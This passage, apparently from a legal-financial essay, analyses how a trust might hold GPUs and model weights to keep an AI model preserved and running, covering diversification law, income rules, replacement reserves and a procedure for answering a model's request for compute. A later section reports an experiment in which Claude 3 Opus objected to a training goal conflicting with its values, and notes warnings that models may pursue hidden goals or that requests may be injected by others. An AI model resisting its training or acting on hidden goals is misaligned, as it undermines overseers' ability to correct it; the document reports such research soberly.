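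The settlor can reduce this risk by listing grounds for complaint in the trust document, for example that the model has not run for 90 days or that the company has only one copy of the weights. An enforcer could then call on the trustee to intervene. If the document lists no grounds, nobody can make a valid call. The document can also appoint an "enquirer", who must check for such problems at least once a year. Where the trust holds its bonds also matters, because the ordinary investment duties still apply to bonds the trustee owns directly but not to bonds placed in the company.

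A developer that regretted its promise might also have some influence over whether the shares are sold. A court can order a sale when keeping the shares no longer fits the settlor's wishes, and the act requires consulting the settlor about those wishes where practicable. Someone with legal standing would have to apply, the court could refuse, and the trust would keep the proceeds. But a sale could leave the model without access to its machines, which may be what the trust was meant to prevent.

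### The duty to diversify

Section 3 of UPIA applies unless the trust document displaces it. The trustee must diversify unless they reasonably determine that, because of special circumstances, not diversifying would better serve the trust's purposes. Most states use this wording, including Utah, where the Utah Code's *Diversification* (2025) took effect in May 2025. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Diversification* (1997) adds "directives of the trust" to special circumstances, so a trustee in Hawaii could rely on the settlor's instruction under section 3 itself.

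The official comment, printed in the Colorado Code's *Diversification* (2021), bases the duty to diversify on a distinction between two kinds of risk. Investors accept the risk of a new technology company because they expect a higher return from it. They can't expect a higher return for the risk of owning too few companies, because they could remove that risk by buying others. During the 1973 oil embargo, for instance, shares in international oil companies fell while those of domestic oil producers and coal companies gained. Someone who owned only international oil companies had taken the second kind of risk.

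A trust with A100s, H100s and B200s is in much the same position as that investor. The chips differ in age and price, and their prices don't move exactly together, but a collapse in demand for AI computing would reduce the value of all three. Holding different GPUs may protect a trust against a defect in one model of chip, but it offers little protection against a fall in the whole market. Shares in a chip maker or a company that rents out GPUs would add to the same exposure.

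No fixed percentage makes a trust's portfolio diversified. According to the comment, a small number of well-chosen securities from different industries can bring much of the benefit, and a small trust can get the rest from a mutual fund. This makes it hard for a trustee to argue that diversifying was impractical, since a trustee who can sell ten servers can put the money into a broad fund the same week.

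The comment gives two examples of circumstances that can override the duty: a heavy tax bill on selling, and a wish to keep a family business. The tax on selling GPUs could be heavy even if they are worth less than the developer paid. A US developer may have already deducted the full cost of its machines, and a trust that receives them as a gift may inherit the developer's tax position. The trust could then owe tax on nearly the whole sale price. Before selling, the trustee should find out how much tax would be due and compare it with the value the machines would lose while the trust kept them.

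Under English law, a trustee must consider diversification as far as is appropriate to the trust's circumstances, but the law does not presume it in the same way. The suitability test in section 4 of the Trustee Act 2000, *Standard investment criteria*, covers both the kind of investment and the particular asset, so a trustee would ask whether GPUs suit this trust and then whether these eight-year-old GPUs do. The *Trustee Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* (2000) confirm that the criteria apply to every power of investment, whether or not it comes from the Act, so a trustee must consider them even if the trust document allows investment in anything. If the servers are held for use rather than as investments, section 4 may not apply to them, but it still applies to the reserve fund.

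### What went wrong in the Janes estate

The best-known American case on a concentrated inheritance is about Kodak shares. Rodney Janes died in May 1973 and left an estate of $3.5 million. His shares were worth $2.5 million, and 71% of that was Kodak. A bank and his 72-year-old widow became executors in July. The following month, a bank officer proposed selling 800 Kodak shares to raise cash and keeping the rest until the trusts under the will received their money. The bank met Mrs. Janes once to discuss investments, in September, and she agreed to sell about 1,200 shares. She had no business training, and nobody explained the risk of keeping the other 12,000.

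Kodak was then trading at about $139. It fell to $109 by the end of the year, $63 a year later and about $40 in March 1978. The bank kept most of the shares until 1986 and 1987.

The bank argued that New York law imposed no duty to diversify unless there was a further "element of hazard", such as poor management or unsteady profits. Kodak had neither, and many professional investors owned it. The New York Court of Appeals refused to limit the duty of prudence to a checklist of a company's qualities in *Estate of Janes, Matter of* (1997). Presiding Justice Denman had already answered the same defence in the court below, in *In re the Estate of Janes* (1996), reasoning that diversification is worthwhile because there is more than one "great stock". She agreed that failing to diversify does not automatically make a trustee liable, but held that the concentration could itself be an unreasonable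 risk.

The bank's own files were damaging evidence against it. Its summaries of the estate were stamped "concentration" beside the Kodak holding, but nothing showed that anyone had considered the risk, and the bank had no investment plan. From 1976, its staff had to explain in writing any holding above 20%, and their explanations were poor or untrue. One form referred to meetings at which Mrs. Janes had directed the bank to keep the shares, and another referred to letters on file, but there had been no such meetings or letters.

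Denman insisted that "the test is prudence, not performance", so a trustee isn't liable just because the price fell. The bank was liable because a careful executor would have acted on what it knew by August 9, 1973, about five weeks after its appointment. The courts applied New York's older prudent person rule, but the criticism also applies readily under UPIA. A trustee who keeps $4 million of GPUs because they are excellent chips is making the bank's argument. A monthly dashboard showing "GPUs: 80%" would be no better than the stamp if nobody discussed the figure.

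### When compute counts as a special circumstance

Painter said special circumstances usually involve property that is important to a family or a trust. He cited a Nebraska case in which the trustee had no duty to diversify out of farmland that had special meaning for the family, and said control of a family business would probably qualify too. He left open whether the Firstar shares qualified. A bank employee had testified that Wood made all his money from the shares and had insisted for years that nobody sell them. That history was not a term of the trust, but a jury could consider it.

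A model's weights fit this description well. Replaceable GPUs need a further argument, and the best is that they match the trust's future costs. A pension fund that owes payments in euros reduces its risk by holding euros, even though this concentrates its assets in one currency. Likewise, a trust that will have to pay for computing is partly protected against price rises if it already owns GPUs.

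Renting an eight-GPU server for a year would have cost a trust about $119,000 at the October 2025 rent of $1.70 per GPU-hour, and about $165,000 at the March 2026 rent of $2.35. A trust that owned the server would have avoided the $46,000 increase. If rents had fallen instead, its server would have been worth less, but the model would have had just as many hours. Owning a server is therefore a risk in dollar terms, but it protects the model's supply of computing better than holding only bonds does.

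The argument is also somewhat stronger because a finished model doesn't change. A cloud company's customers may come to prefer a newer chip, but a server that runs a particular set of weights today can run them equally well in three years if its parts still work. The trustee may regret missing a cheaper and faster machine, but the model has not lost anything it was promised.

However, this protection covers only the hours the model will use. If the model needs one server and the trust owns ten, the other nine are a bet on the price of GPUs. The protection also lasts only for the hardware's working life. A trustee can't run a server today and save the GPU-hours for 2046, and if the server is stored unused until then, nobody may be able to repair or connect it. To match costs twenty years away, the trust would have to buy one generation of hardware after another, at whatever price each sold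 for at the time.

A trustee also has to explain why the trust should own GPUs when it could rent them. A three-year rental at a fixed price protects against rising rents and leaves the provider with most of the risk that the hardware's resale value will fall. The trustee might reasonably prefer to own if the provider could go bankrupt, if the trust document requires machines outside the developer's control, or if no provider will accept the model. But if a financially sound provider offers the same hours for less than ownership would cost, a trustee who wants to match the trust's assets to its future computing costs has a reason to sign the contract and sell the GPUs.

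No court has applied the special-circumstances exception to compute. A trustee relying on it would do best to claim it for a stated number of machines over a stated period, since the whole collection almost certainly won't qualify just because some of it does.

### An asset held for control

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust whose main asset produces almost no financial return. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as the company's outside lawyers, describe it as it stood in 2023. The trustees hold a special class of Anthropic shares that carries a very small financial claim but gives them the power to elect a growing number of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. The trust's purpose is to make the company combine profit with its mission of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

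If a trust holds nearly all its assets in one private company's shares to give the trustees power over the board, selling those shares to buy an index fund would defeat the trust's purpose. This is a very clear case for not diversifying, although no court has had to decide it.

The comparison is more useful to a trustee who holds weights than to one who holds GPUs. The Anthropic shares don't wear out, no other asset gives the same votes, and the trustees risk little money by keeping them. A trust that holds GPUs has a large sum at stake and can get the same service elsewhere. Morley and colleagues also report that the trust agreement lets Anthropic and certain groups of its shareholders enforce the trust. The settlor of a trust meant to hold a developer to a promise would need to find an enforcer outside the developer.

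### Recording the reasons and reviewing them

Courts disagree about how much a trustee has to write down. In the Rockefeller case, the bank's records listed its transactions and annual reviews but rarely gave reasons. Mella accepted expert evidence that this was normal for banks in the 1960s. In *Matter of Hunter*, another Kodak case, a New York appeal court in 2012 upheld findings against a trustee that had kept a concentrated holding without a plan that included diversifying it. The trustee had also broken its own policies and could not show that it had considered whether keeping the shares served the beneficiaries in light of the trust's purposes.

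One difference is that the Rockefeller trustee was diversifying, as the law encourages, while the trustee in *Hunter* was not. A trustee who keeps a large block of GPUs is closer to the *Hunter* trustee and shouldn't rely on the leniency shown in the Rockefeller case. A trustee with poor records can still win, as the reversal in the Dumont case shows, but will find it much harder to prove what they were thinking.

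For compute, a written record of a page or two should be enough. In it, the trustee would identify the clause they rely on, the number of machines the model needs and the evidence for that number. They would also compare a dealer's written offer with the cost of keeping the machines and the price of renting the same hours of compute. A trustee who claims special circumstances should explain them in the record and say when they will end. The trustee should sign and date the record before the outcome is known.

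Neither English nor American law sets an interval for reviewing investments. A GPU that loses 40% of its value in a year loses about 12% in a quarter, so an annual review designed for bonds is too slow. Quarterly reviews seem about right, with an extra one whenever the model stops running, a hosting contract nears its end or rents move sharply. Section 5 of the *Trustee Act 2000* also requires English trustees to take proper advice when reviewing investments, unless they reasonably conclude that it is unnecessary. The adviser needs practical experience of financial and other relevant matters. For a rack of servers, that may mean asking an equipment dealer or a data-centre engineer as well as a stockbroker.

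### The $5 million trust under two purposes

Suppose the $4 million in the opening example is sixteen used H100 servers worth $250,000 each, and the trust document contains only a general power to keep property received from the settlor. After *Wood*, that clause probably doesn't remove the duty to diversify. With 80% of the fund in one kind of hardware, the trustee needs a special circumstance to justify keeping each server. The figures below ignore tax and selling costs.

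If the purpose is to run the model for the next three years, the trustee can probably find a reason to keep the servers. An engineer reports that the model needs eight servers around the clock, which comes to 1,681,920 GPU-hours over the three years. If the servers lose 40% of their value each year, the eight will fall from $2 million to $432,000. Running them at $0.70 per GPU-hour adds about $1.18 million, so keeping them costs about $2.75 million, or $1.63 per GPU-hour. That is less than the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 and slightly less than the low rent of a year earlier. If the servers were worthless after three years, the cost would rise to $1.89 per GPU-hour, which is still below the October 2026 price.

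The other eight servers have no such justification. Running all sixteen would cost about $785,000 a year and use up the $1 million of bonds in about fifteen months. The trustee should sell these eight and invest the $2 million proceeds in the reserve fund. GPUs would still make up 40% of the trust, which is a large share, but the trustee could justify each remaining server by the model's work. If GPU prices then halved, the model would still get its three years.

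If the purpose is to fund the model in twenty years, and the model will not run before then, the matching argument fails completely, because none of these servers will supply the hours the trust has to pay for. At a 40% annual loss, $4 million of GPUs would be worth about $146 by 2046. The formula isn't reliable over so long a period, but no plausible rate would leave the trust with much.

| | Before any sale | Run the model for three years | Fund the model in twenty years |
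|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $4 million | $2 million | $0 |
| Bonds and other securities | $1 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| Loss if GPU prices halve | 40% | 20% | None directly |

The trustee with the twenty-year purpose might want to rent the servers to outside customers before selling them. In the first year, a $250,000 server would lose $100,000 of value and cost about $49,000 to run. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, customers would have to rent it about 78% of the time for the trust to break even. At $1.70, the trust would lose money even if the server were never idle. A trustee with firm contracts at the higher rent might justify keeping one or two servers, but would struggle to justify keeping all sixteen.

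Either trustee should sell unneeded servers quickly. The court found no fault with the Rockefeller trustee for taking fifteen months to sell about 70% of its oil shares, but at the assumed rate GPUs would lose 47% of their value in that time. On the full $4 million, the first month's delay would cost about $167,000. The trustee should therefore ask several dealers for offers in the first weeks and have a good reason for turning down the best one.

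The trustees' written reasons and reviews would also differ. The trustee with the three-year purpose would record the engineer's estimate and compare it with the usage logs each quarter. If the model turned out to need only five servers, the trustee would no longer have a reason to keep the other three and should sell them too. The trustee with the twenty-year purpose would record that the trust has no use for computing until 2046, and would then review an ordinary portfolio.

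A developer might want three years of computing now and more in twenty years. The trustee would still keep eight servers and sell eight. After paying to run the model for three years, the trust would have about $1.8 million of its $3 million reserve left, before investment returns and fees, plus whatever the old servers fetched. That money would have to pay for computing in 2046 at a price nobody can forecast.

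## Paying for replacement and making the fund last

A trust can run a server for five years and be left with an old machine and no money to replace it, even though its purpose will last for decades more. Trust law dealt with a similar problem long before computers, because people often left wasting assets to one relative for life and then to another.

### The old English duty to sell

Trust law separates capital ("principal" in American statutes), which is the property itself, from income, which is what the property earns. A will might give A the income for life and B the capital when A dies. Suppose the property is a £300,000 server that earns £85,000 a year after costs. If A dies after five years, A will have collected £425,000, and B will get a machine worth perhaps £60,000.

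Judges developed a rule against this result from *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth*, an 1802 case. The Ministry of Justice's *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013* (2013), the official notes to the statute of that name, describes the rule. It applied when a will left the residue of an estate, meaning whatever remained after debts and specific gifts, to people in succession. The trustee had to sell any unauthorised wasting or hazardous investments, other than land, and reinvest the money. Until the sale, A received only interest on the property's estimated value, traditionally at 4%. For the server, that would be £12,000 a year, and the other £73,000 would stay in the fund for B.

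Section 1 of the *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013* removed the duty to sell and the interest calculation for new trusts, unless the trust document restores them. The *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013 (Commencement No.1) Order 2013* brought the change into force on October 1, 2013. Trustees may still sell, but if they keep the server, A now receives the actual rent. The Ministry of Justice notes that lawyers usually excluded the rule from the trusts they drafted. In most other trusts, trustees either ignored it or had to make complex calculations, generally over very small sums.

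Even before 2013, the duty to sell would not have applied to a developer's trust for a model, because a company does not make a will and the trust has no separate beneficiaries like A and B. But if the trustee spends everything the hardware earns before 2046, a model due to run that year is in much the same position as B.

### Income and principal in American law

The current American model statute is the Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act of 2018. California was the seventh state to enact it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *California Replaces a Trust Investment Law* (2023), and many other states still use older versions. Two of its sections could apply to GPUs that a trust rents to third parties.

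Section 410 covers a "liquidating asset", one that will lose some or all of its value because it will produce receipts for only a limited time. The Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act* (2023) gives leaseholds, patents, copyrights and royalty rights as examples. In Kansas, the trustee puts receipts into income up to 4% of the asset's value and the rest into principal. If the trustee cannot determine the value, the trustee puts 10% of each receipt into income.

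Section 503 deals with depreciation, which *Transfer from income to principal for depreciation* (Colorado Revised Statutes, 2023) defines as loss of value through wear, decay, corrosion or "gradual obsolescence". The asset must be tangible and have a useful life of more than a year. The trustee may move a reasonable amount of the asset's net cash receipts from income to principal. This transfer was once compulsory, but according to the drafters' comments in a Maine Legislature bill, the 1997 version of the act left it to the trustee's discretion.

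A GPU arguably fits both section 410, on liquidating assets, and section 503, on depreciation. It will earn rent for only a few years, but the listed examples of liquidating assets are all legal rights, whereas section 503 describes equipment that becomes obsolete. The act also has a section on rental property, which treats rent from movable goods as income. The better reading is probably that GPU rent starts as income and the trustee then transfers part of it to principal for depreciation. The trustee cannot use both methods for the same asset, because section 503 bars a transfer to the extent that the trustee already accounts for the asset under section 410.

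### One year's GPU rent

Suppose a trust rents out a $300,000 server with eight H100s. EconoTimes put the October 2026 price at $2.74 per GPU-hour, based on completed rentals. At that price, the server brings in about $134,400 a year if customers use it 70% of the time. Hosting and maintenance cost about $49,000.

| Rule | To income, before running costs | To principal |
|---|---|---|
| Section 410 in Kansas, value known | $12,000 | $122,400 |
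| Section 410 in Kansas, value unknown | $13,440 | $120,960 |
| Section 410 in Florida, first year | $15,000 | $119,400 |
| Rental rule with a $44,310 transfer for depreciation | $90,090 | $44,310 |

Florida's figure comes from Florida Statutes' *Liquidating asset* (2024), which gives income 5% of the asset's carrying value (its value in the trust's accounts) at the start of each period. Any amount that goes to principal then reduces the carrying value. After one year the server's carrying value would fall to $180,600, so income would receive $9,030 in the second year. If the rent stayed the same, the carrying value would reach zero during the third year, and all later rent would go to principal.

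Section 410 works badly for a server because the act normally charges ordinary running costs to income. In Kansas, the income account would receive $12,000 and owe $49,000 in running costs, while principal would gain $122,400. This problem would rarely arise with a patent, which costs far less to hold. The rental rule, by contrast, leaves about $41,000 of income after running costs and the transfer. A trustee with many rented servers could also account for them as a separate business under section 403, which allows the trustee to hold back cash for replacement equipment before deciding how much counts as income.

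### When no human takes income or capital

These labels determine who gets paid in a family trust, but they usually matter little in a trust with one purpose and no human beneficiary, because money from either account can go towards that purpose.

The division of receipts between income and principal matters again if the settlor writes that the trustee may spend "only the income" on computing. Under the Kansas rule, the rented server would then contribute nothing to the model's computing after costs. Under the rental rule, a trustee who chose not to make a depreciation transfer could spend $85,400 a year until the server was worthless. A better clause would require a replacement reserve and state the yearly spending as a sum or as a percentage of the fund.

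English charities had a similar difficulty. A charity with a permanent endowment could normally spend income but not capital, so its trustees had to choose investments partly by whether the return would count as income or capital. The 2013 act lets trustees choose to invest for total return and then decide how much to spend. Regulations can require them to maintain the fund's long-term value as far as practicable. This is a good pattern for a model's trust, although a trust with a fixed end date may have no reason to maintain its value indefinitely.

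Percentage spending also has a precedent in funds for the upkeep of graves. The Missouri House of Representatives' *Trust and Estate Administration* summarizes a bill to adopt the 2018 act. Under the bill, the cemetery operator would choose a definition of income based on a percentage of the fund, and the trustee would have no discretion to change the rate. A developer could similarly fix the rate in the trust document, which would prevent a later dispute over what the trustee may spend.

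The trustee must still choose between spending now and making the money last longer. In the earlier example, the trust had $1.8 million left after running its model for three years. Suppose the money earns 3% a year after inflation, and running the model on a rented eight-GPU server costs $192,000 a year. The money lasts about 11 years if the trustee keeps running the model. If the trustee instead waits until 2046, the fund grows to nearly $3 million in today's money, enough for about 21 years. Waiting therefore gives the model almost twice as much computing, provided that its weights survive, prices don't rise faster than inflation, and the trust is still allowed to exist.

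The trustee of a trust for "the model and its successors" has to decide how to divide money among the models as well as when to spend it. The trust document should define "successor", because a developer might apply the word to a lightly retrained copy, a new version, or an unrelated model with the same product name. It should also state whether the trustee may stop running the original in order to run a newer model. Without such terms, the trustee would do well to pay for preserving every model the trust's purpose covers before paying to run any of them, because preservation is cheap and a lost file cannot be replaced.

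### Saving for the next server

The depreciation rule in section 503 cannot pay for replacing a server that runs the trust's own model, because that server has no cash receipts to transfer. The trustee has to save for the next one out of the reserve fund. If C is the price of the next server, S is what the old one will fetch, n is the number of years until the purchase and r is the yearly return on the savings, the amount to set aside at the end of each year is:

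A = (C − S)r / ((1 + r)^n − 1)

The formula comes from adding up the deposits and their interest. The first deposit earns interest for n − 1 years and the last earns none, so together they grow to A × ((1 + r)^n − 1) / r. That total must equal C − S, the part of the price that selling the old server won't cover.

For a $300,000 server with a $60,000 resale value, a five-year life and a 4% return:

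A = $240,000 × 0.04 / (1.04^5 − 1) = about $44,310

The five deposits come to $221,550, and interest supplies the other $18,450.

| Change to the assumptions | Yearly deposit |
|---|---|
| None | $44,310 |
| The savings earn nothing | $48,000 |
| The server lasts three years | $76,884 |
| Server prices rise 5% a year | $59,613 |
| A $150,000 server can do the same work | $16,616 |

The deposit depends far more on the hardware's useful life than on the fund's return. Shortening the useful life to three years raises the deposit by 74%, while earning no interest raises it by only 8%. Published estimates of a GPU's life vary widely, so a trustee should spend more time on that estimate than on seeking another half a percentage point of return.

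The three-year figure applies if the server's value falls to $60,000 two years early. If its value instead falls by the same percentage each year and reaches $60,000 after five years, a trustee who chooses to replace it after three would get about $114,000 for it. The deposit would then be about $59,500.

A trustee who plans to replace a server after five years but has to do it after three will have saved about $138,300. Even if the old server sells for $60,000, the trust will be about $101,700 short. If the server has failed and can't be sold, the shortfall will be about $161,700. The trustee could keep extra cash for this, or rent computing until the trust has saved enough.

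C is the price of the next server, so the price of the old one is useful only as a guide. The computing power a finished model needs doesn't grow each year, and a newer, smaller machine might run it as well as the old one did. But server makers raised their prices in 2026, so the trustee can't rely on hardware getting cheaper and should get a new quote at least once a year.

The Colorado Revised Statutes do not require a trustee to hold money transferred for depreciation separately. A trustee saving for a known purchase, such as a replacement server, should still keep a separate account, and probably hold the money in government bonds that mature around the purchase date. Shares might earn more, but they could lose a third of their value just before the old server fails.

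### Keeping a model and running it

Storing a model costs so much less than running it that a trust could easily afford to store a model forever but run it for only a few years. To pay a yearly cost P indefinitely from a fund that earns a yearly return r, the trust needs P / r. If r is the return after inflation, say 3%, the spending can rise with general prices while the fund keeps its real value.

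Running eight H100s all year at $2.74 an hour each costs about $192,000, so the trust needs a fund of about $6.4 million. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes two terabytes. Storing one copy costs about $552 a year at $0.023 per gigabyte-month, Amazon's price for standard storage in its main US region in late 2016. That requires a fund of about $18,400. Even if the storage price tripled, the trust would need only about $55,200.

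The cost of running the model depends heavily on which rental price the trustee uses.

| Price per GPU-hour | Eight GPUs for a year | Fund needed at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70, one-year contracts in October 2025 | $119,000 | $4.0 million |
| $2.74, completed rentals in October 2026 | $192,000 | $6.4 million |
| $2.95, implied price in late November 2026 | $207,000 | $6.9 million |
| $3.53, median advertised rate in October 2026 | $247,000 | $8.2 million |

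These prices will change, and nobody will be renting out H100s in fifty years, so the calculation uses eight H100s to represent a certain amount of computing. If the price of that computing falls by 2% a year relative to other prices, the trust needs about $3.8 million. If it rises by 1% a year, the trust needs $9.6 million, the same as if computing prices kept up with inflation and the real return were 2%.

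Owning servers could cost less than renting. With a 3% real return, the yearly deposit for replacement is about $45,200, and running costs add $49,000. Paying both indefinitely requires a fund of about $3.1 million, plus $300,000 for the first server, for a total of $3.4 million. If each server lasts only three years, the total rises to $4.5 million. This is less than the $6.4 million needed to rent at the October 2026 price, but more than the $4.0 million needed at the price a year earlier. The case for owning is fairly weak if the trustee expects both short-lived hardware and a return to low rents.

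Reducing the model's hours has a larger effect than any of this. The 7,000 GPU-hours a year in the earlier example cost about $24,700 at the advertised rate. A fund of $824,000 would cover that indefinitely, so a settlor who cannot afford to run the model continuously could still promise it regular running time.

### Costs missing from these estimates

The $6.4 million and $18,400 figures don't quite apply to the same model. Eight H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, have 640 gigabytes in total, which is too little for a two-terabyte model. That model would need at least 25 GPUs, or in practice four eight-GPU servers. Renting those all year at $2.74 per GPU per hour costs about $768,000 and requires a fund of $25.6 million.

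Compressing the weights from sixteen bits per parameter to four would reduce the file to about 500 gigabytes and let it fit on one server, but compression can change a model's answers. If the trust's terms require running the original model, the trustee needs to know whether a compressed copy counts, and should keep the uncompressed file either way.

Paying people costs more than storing the model. If the trust keeps a second copy with another provider, the two copies cost $1,104 a year. To test a restoration once a year, the trust would pay $180 to download one copy at an assumed $0.09 per gigabyte and about $2,700 to rent 32 GPUs for a day at the advertised rate. Two days of an engineer's time might add $3,000. If the trustee, the enforcer and an accountant together charge $15,000, preserving the model costs about $22,000 a year and needs a fund of about $733,000, roughly forty times the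 figure for storage alone.

Most of that money pays for work that a trust could share among several models. Storing and testing a second model of the same size would add about $7,000 a year, but the professional fees might hardly change. Small trusts may save more by pooling their administration than by looking for cheaper storage.

The trust may also owe tax on its investment returns, so a 3% return after inflation might require closer to 4% before tax. A trust that runs its model also needs security staff or a contractor, and someone to move the model to new hardware when the old kind is no longer available.

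Returns also vary from year to year. If a $6.4 million fund loses 20% in its first year and still pays $192,000 for computing, about $4.9 million remains. At 3%, it can support only about $148,000 a year. The trustee could cut the model's hours by 23%, or keep them unchanged and run out of money in about 50 years. A trust document that sets spending as a percentage of the fund makes the cut automatically, but the cost of preserving the weights should come out first.

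### When the trust has to end

A trust that must end needs a smaller fund than one that lasts forever. At the same cost and return, running eight H100s requires about $3.0 million for the 21 years Illinois allows and about $6.0 million for the 90 years Arizona allows.

An Illinois trust with $6.4 million that spent only its real return would still have $6.4 million in today's money when it ended. That money would go to whoever the document names, or possibly back to the developer. A trustee who preserves capital under a 21-year limit is therefore saving for that recipient at the model's expense, which recreates the old conflict between current and remainder beneficiaries. The settlor should say plainly that the trustee may spend all of the capital. A recipient who wants money sooner might also ask a court to declare that about half of the fund is surplus under section 409 of the Uniform Trust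 Code.

Waiting to run the model can leave it little time before the trust must end. An Illinois trust created in December 2026 would have to end in December 2047, so a model due to start running in 2046 would get less than two years. In Arizona the trust could continue until 2116.

The trustee should also plan hardware purchases backwards from the end date. With a new server every five years, a 21-year trust would buy its last one in year 20 and use it for only one year. Renting for that year would cost about $192,000 at the October price. Buying would cost $300,000 plus running costs, less the server's resale value. If the trustee rents, the deposits for that last replacement can go towards computing instead.

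The trust document should also name a custodian to take the model's weights when the trust ends, and it should set aside money to store them. Otherwise the weights could pass with the leftover property to a recipient who has no duty to keep them.

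## Answering a model's request to turn money into compute

Suppose a trust holds $1 million in bonds for a model, and the model asks the trustee to turn the money into compute. The request could mean three things. The model may want to run now, perhaps to think through a question about its own values. It may want the trust to secure computing time for a later date. Or it may expect GPU prices to rise and want the trust to buy some GPUs first.

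A trustee who pays to run the model now is spending the fund on its purpose, much as a school trust does when it pays a teacher. The trustee has to show that the computing was needed for that purpose and that the price was fair, but isn't expected to get the money back.

Securing compute time for later use is an investment decision, because the trust could hold bonds until the model needs the hours and buy them then. Even if the model will certainly use the hours, the trustee has to explain why holding a contract or a machine in the meantime is better than holding bonds. Buying GPUs in the hope that their price will rise is also an investment, and the model's needs don't justify it.

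The trustee can usually tell which request it is by asking how many hours of compute are needed and when. If the model can provide neither a number nor a date, the request is for the trustee to speculate.

### From a request to a purchase

No statute sets out a procedure for such requests, but a trustee's general duties suggest six steps.

1. Check that the trust document allows the purchase, at this date and for this amount.
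2. Confirm that the request came from the model, and that the model repeats it when asked again.
3. Screen the intended use for harm and illegality.
4. Compare the costs of renting, reserving, owning and waiting.
5. Buy in stages.
6. Record the reasons on the day of each purchase.

If the trust document bars any payment until investigators have checked the model's conduct, the trustee must refuse even a sensible request to buy compute.

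The trustee needs an engineer to confirm where a request came from, because someone could have written it in the model's name or hidden instructions in the model's prompt. The engineer should check that the weights' checksum matches the one recorded at transfer, load them on a machine the developer doesn't control, and ask the model a neutral question that the trustee wrote. The model also has reason to doubt the trustee, since developers often test models with invented situations. Redwood Research suggests a norm that developers never lie to a model when its prompt contains a special marker that only the developer can produce. A trustee could use its own marker if the developer agreed to teach the model what it meant.

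One answer isn't enough, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The trustee could ask 100 times in fresh sessions, giving accurate costs and varying the wording and the order of the options. If 60 answers favour computing now, the true rate is probably between about 50% and 70%, allowing only for sampling error. If a second wording lowers the count to 25, the answers depend heavily on the wording and are weak evidence of what the model prefers. Redwood Research warns that some models may be fragmented, pursuing hidden goals in some contexts but not others, and that some may agree to a deal for no particular reason. The trustee should therefore ask again a month later, before spending a large sum.

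### What Claude asked for when offered money

In an experiment, Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Claude 3 Opus money for objecting to its instructions. According to Greenblatt's January 2025 account, the first instance to object secured a budget of $2,000, and each later instance added half as much as the one before, so the total could approach $4,000 but never exceed it. Fish then held follow-up conversations with seven instances to find out what the model wanted.

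None of their requests was for compute. Some instances asked to support causes connected with the harm they had objected to, such as vaccination campaigns, protecting elderly people from scams, and animal welfare. Others asked to fund work on the ethical development of AI. Fish gave $2,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Claude had named, $1,500 to a fund for recommended animal charities, and $500 to a global development fund as a proxy for the remaining requests. One instance answered that it had no interests or needs that required a budget.

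Fish did much of what a trustee would do when he turned conflicting answers into one set of payments. But seven conversations are too few to measure a preference. He also influenced the answers by pushing for something easier to carry out when an instance proposed something complicated, such as a research programme or a workshop. That was reasonable for $4,000, but a trustee with a larger fund should record the model's first answer before suggesting alternatives.

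Greenblatt also ran a comparison that a trustee could copy. With no money on offer, Claude objected in 75% to 85% of cases, depending on the setting, but in only 0.5% when he removed the training goal that conflicted with its values. The objections were therefore a response to the goal rather than a habit of taking any option the prompt offered. A trustee could offer the model time on a machine that cannot run it. If the model asks for that as often as it asks for useful computing time, its requests are weak evidence that it wants the useful time.

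### How much weight the request carries

If the trust's purpose is to further the model's interests, a stable request is good evidence of what those interests are, and a trustee would need a reason to ignore it. But the request isn't an instruction, and it probably deserves about the same weight as the letter of wishes that people often leave when they set up a family trust, which the trustees should consider but may depart from.

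The model's request also does not excuse a bad purchase. The model's consent has no legal effect, so a trustee who signs a three-year contract for eight servers when the model needs one cannot defend the contract by showing that the model requested it.

Buying in stages limits how much money a mistake can waste. If a model asks for $120,000 of computing, the trustee might release $10,000 a month and check the usage logs before each payment. Buying in stages also spreads the purchases over several prices. On Ornn, the H100 price rose from $2.69 per GPU-hour to $3.28 in the month to September 7, 2026, according to 정. For $100,000, a trustee could have bought about 37,200 hours at the start of that month or 30,500 at the end. Spending half on each date would have bought about 33,800. Buying in stages makes a very bad result less likely, though it doesn't raise the number of hours a trustee should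 expect to get.

### When waiting buys more computing

Whether the model gets more computing by waiting depends on two rates. Let F be the money in the fund and r the yearly rate at which it grows. After t years, the fund holds F × e^(rt). Let P be today's price for a unit of useful computation and g the yearly rate at which that price falls, so that the price after t years is P × e^(−gt). Dividing the money by the price gives the amount of computing it buys:

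F × e^(rt) / (P × e^(−gt)) = (F / P) × e^((r + g)t)

A fund of F buys F / P units of compute at today's price P. If the fund grows at rate r and the price falls at rate g, waiting t years multiplies that amount by e^((r + g)t), so waiting buys more compute if r + g is above zero. When prices rise, g is negative, and waiting buys more only if the fund grows faster than prices do.

The price of computing can rise, as it did in the winter of 2025–26. In October 2025, at $1.70 per GPU-hour on a one-year contract, $1 million bought about 588,000 H100-hours. By March 2026 the price was $2.35, and the same money bought about 426,000, or 28% fewer. Over those five months g was about −0.78 a year. A fund earning 4% a year would have bought about 433,000 hours in March, so the interest would have recovered only 7,000 of the 163,000 hours lost.

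Longer records show the opposite. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. The table uses that rate and some slower ones, and assumes a fund that earns 3% a year after inflation.

| Price of computing | Computing bought after one year | Computing bought after five years |
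|---|---|---|
| Rises 10% a year | 0.94 times today's | 0.72 times |
| Stays the same | 1.03 times | 1.16 times |
| A dollar buys 6% more each year | 1.09 times | 1.55 times |
| A dollar buys 49% more each year | 1.53 times | 8.5 times |

The 6% row also comes from Epoch AI's data. It is the yearly improvement from 2023 to mid-2024, before Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived and the rate jumped to roughly 100% a year. A trustee who plans to wait eighteen months could easily see little improvement in that time. Over ten years the starting date matters much less, though nobody can promise that the trend will last that long.

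### Choosing the right rate

Epoch AI measures the peak performance that a chip buyer gets for the purchase price. A trust that rents chips may not benefit when that measure improves, because owners can charge more when chips are scarce and keep the gain. Epoch AI's data also end in December 2025, before most of the rise in rental prices.

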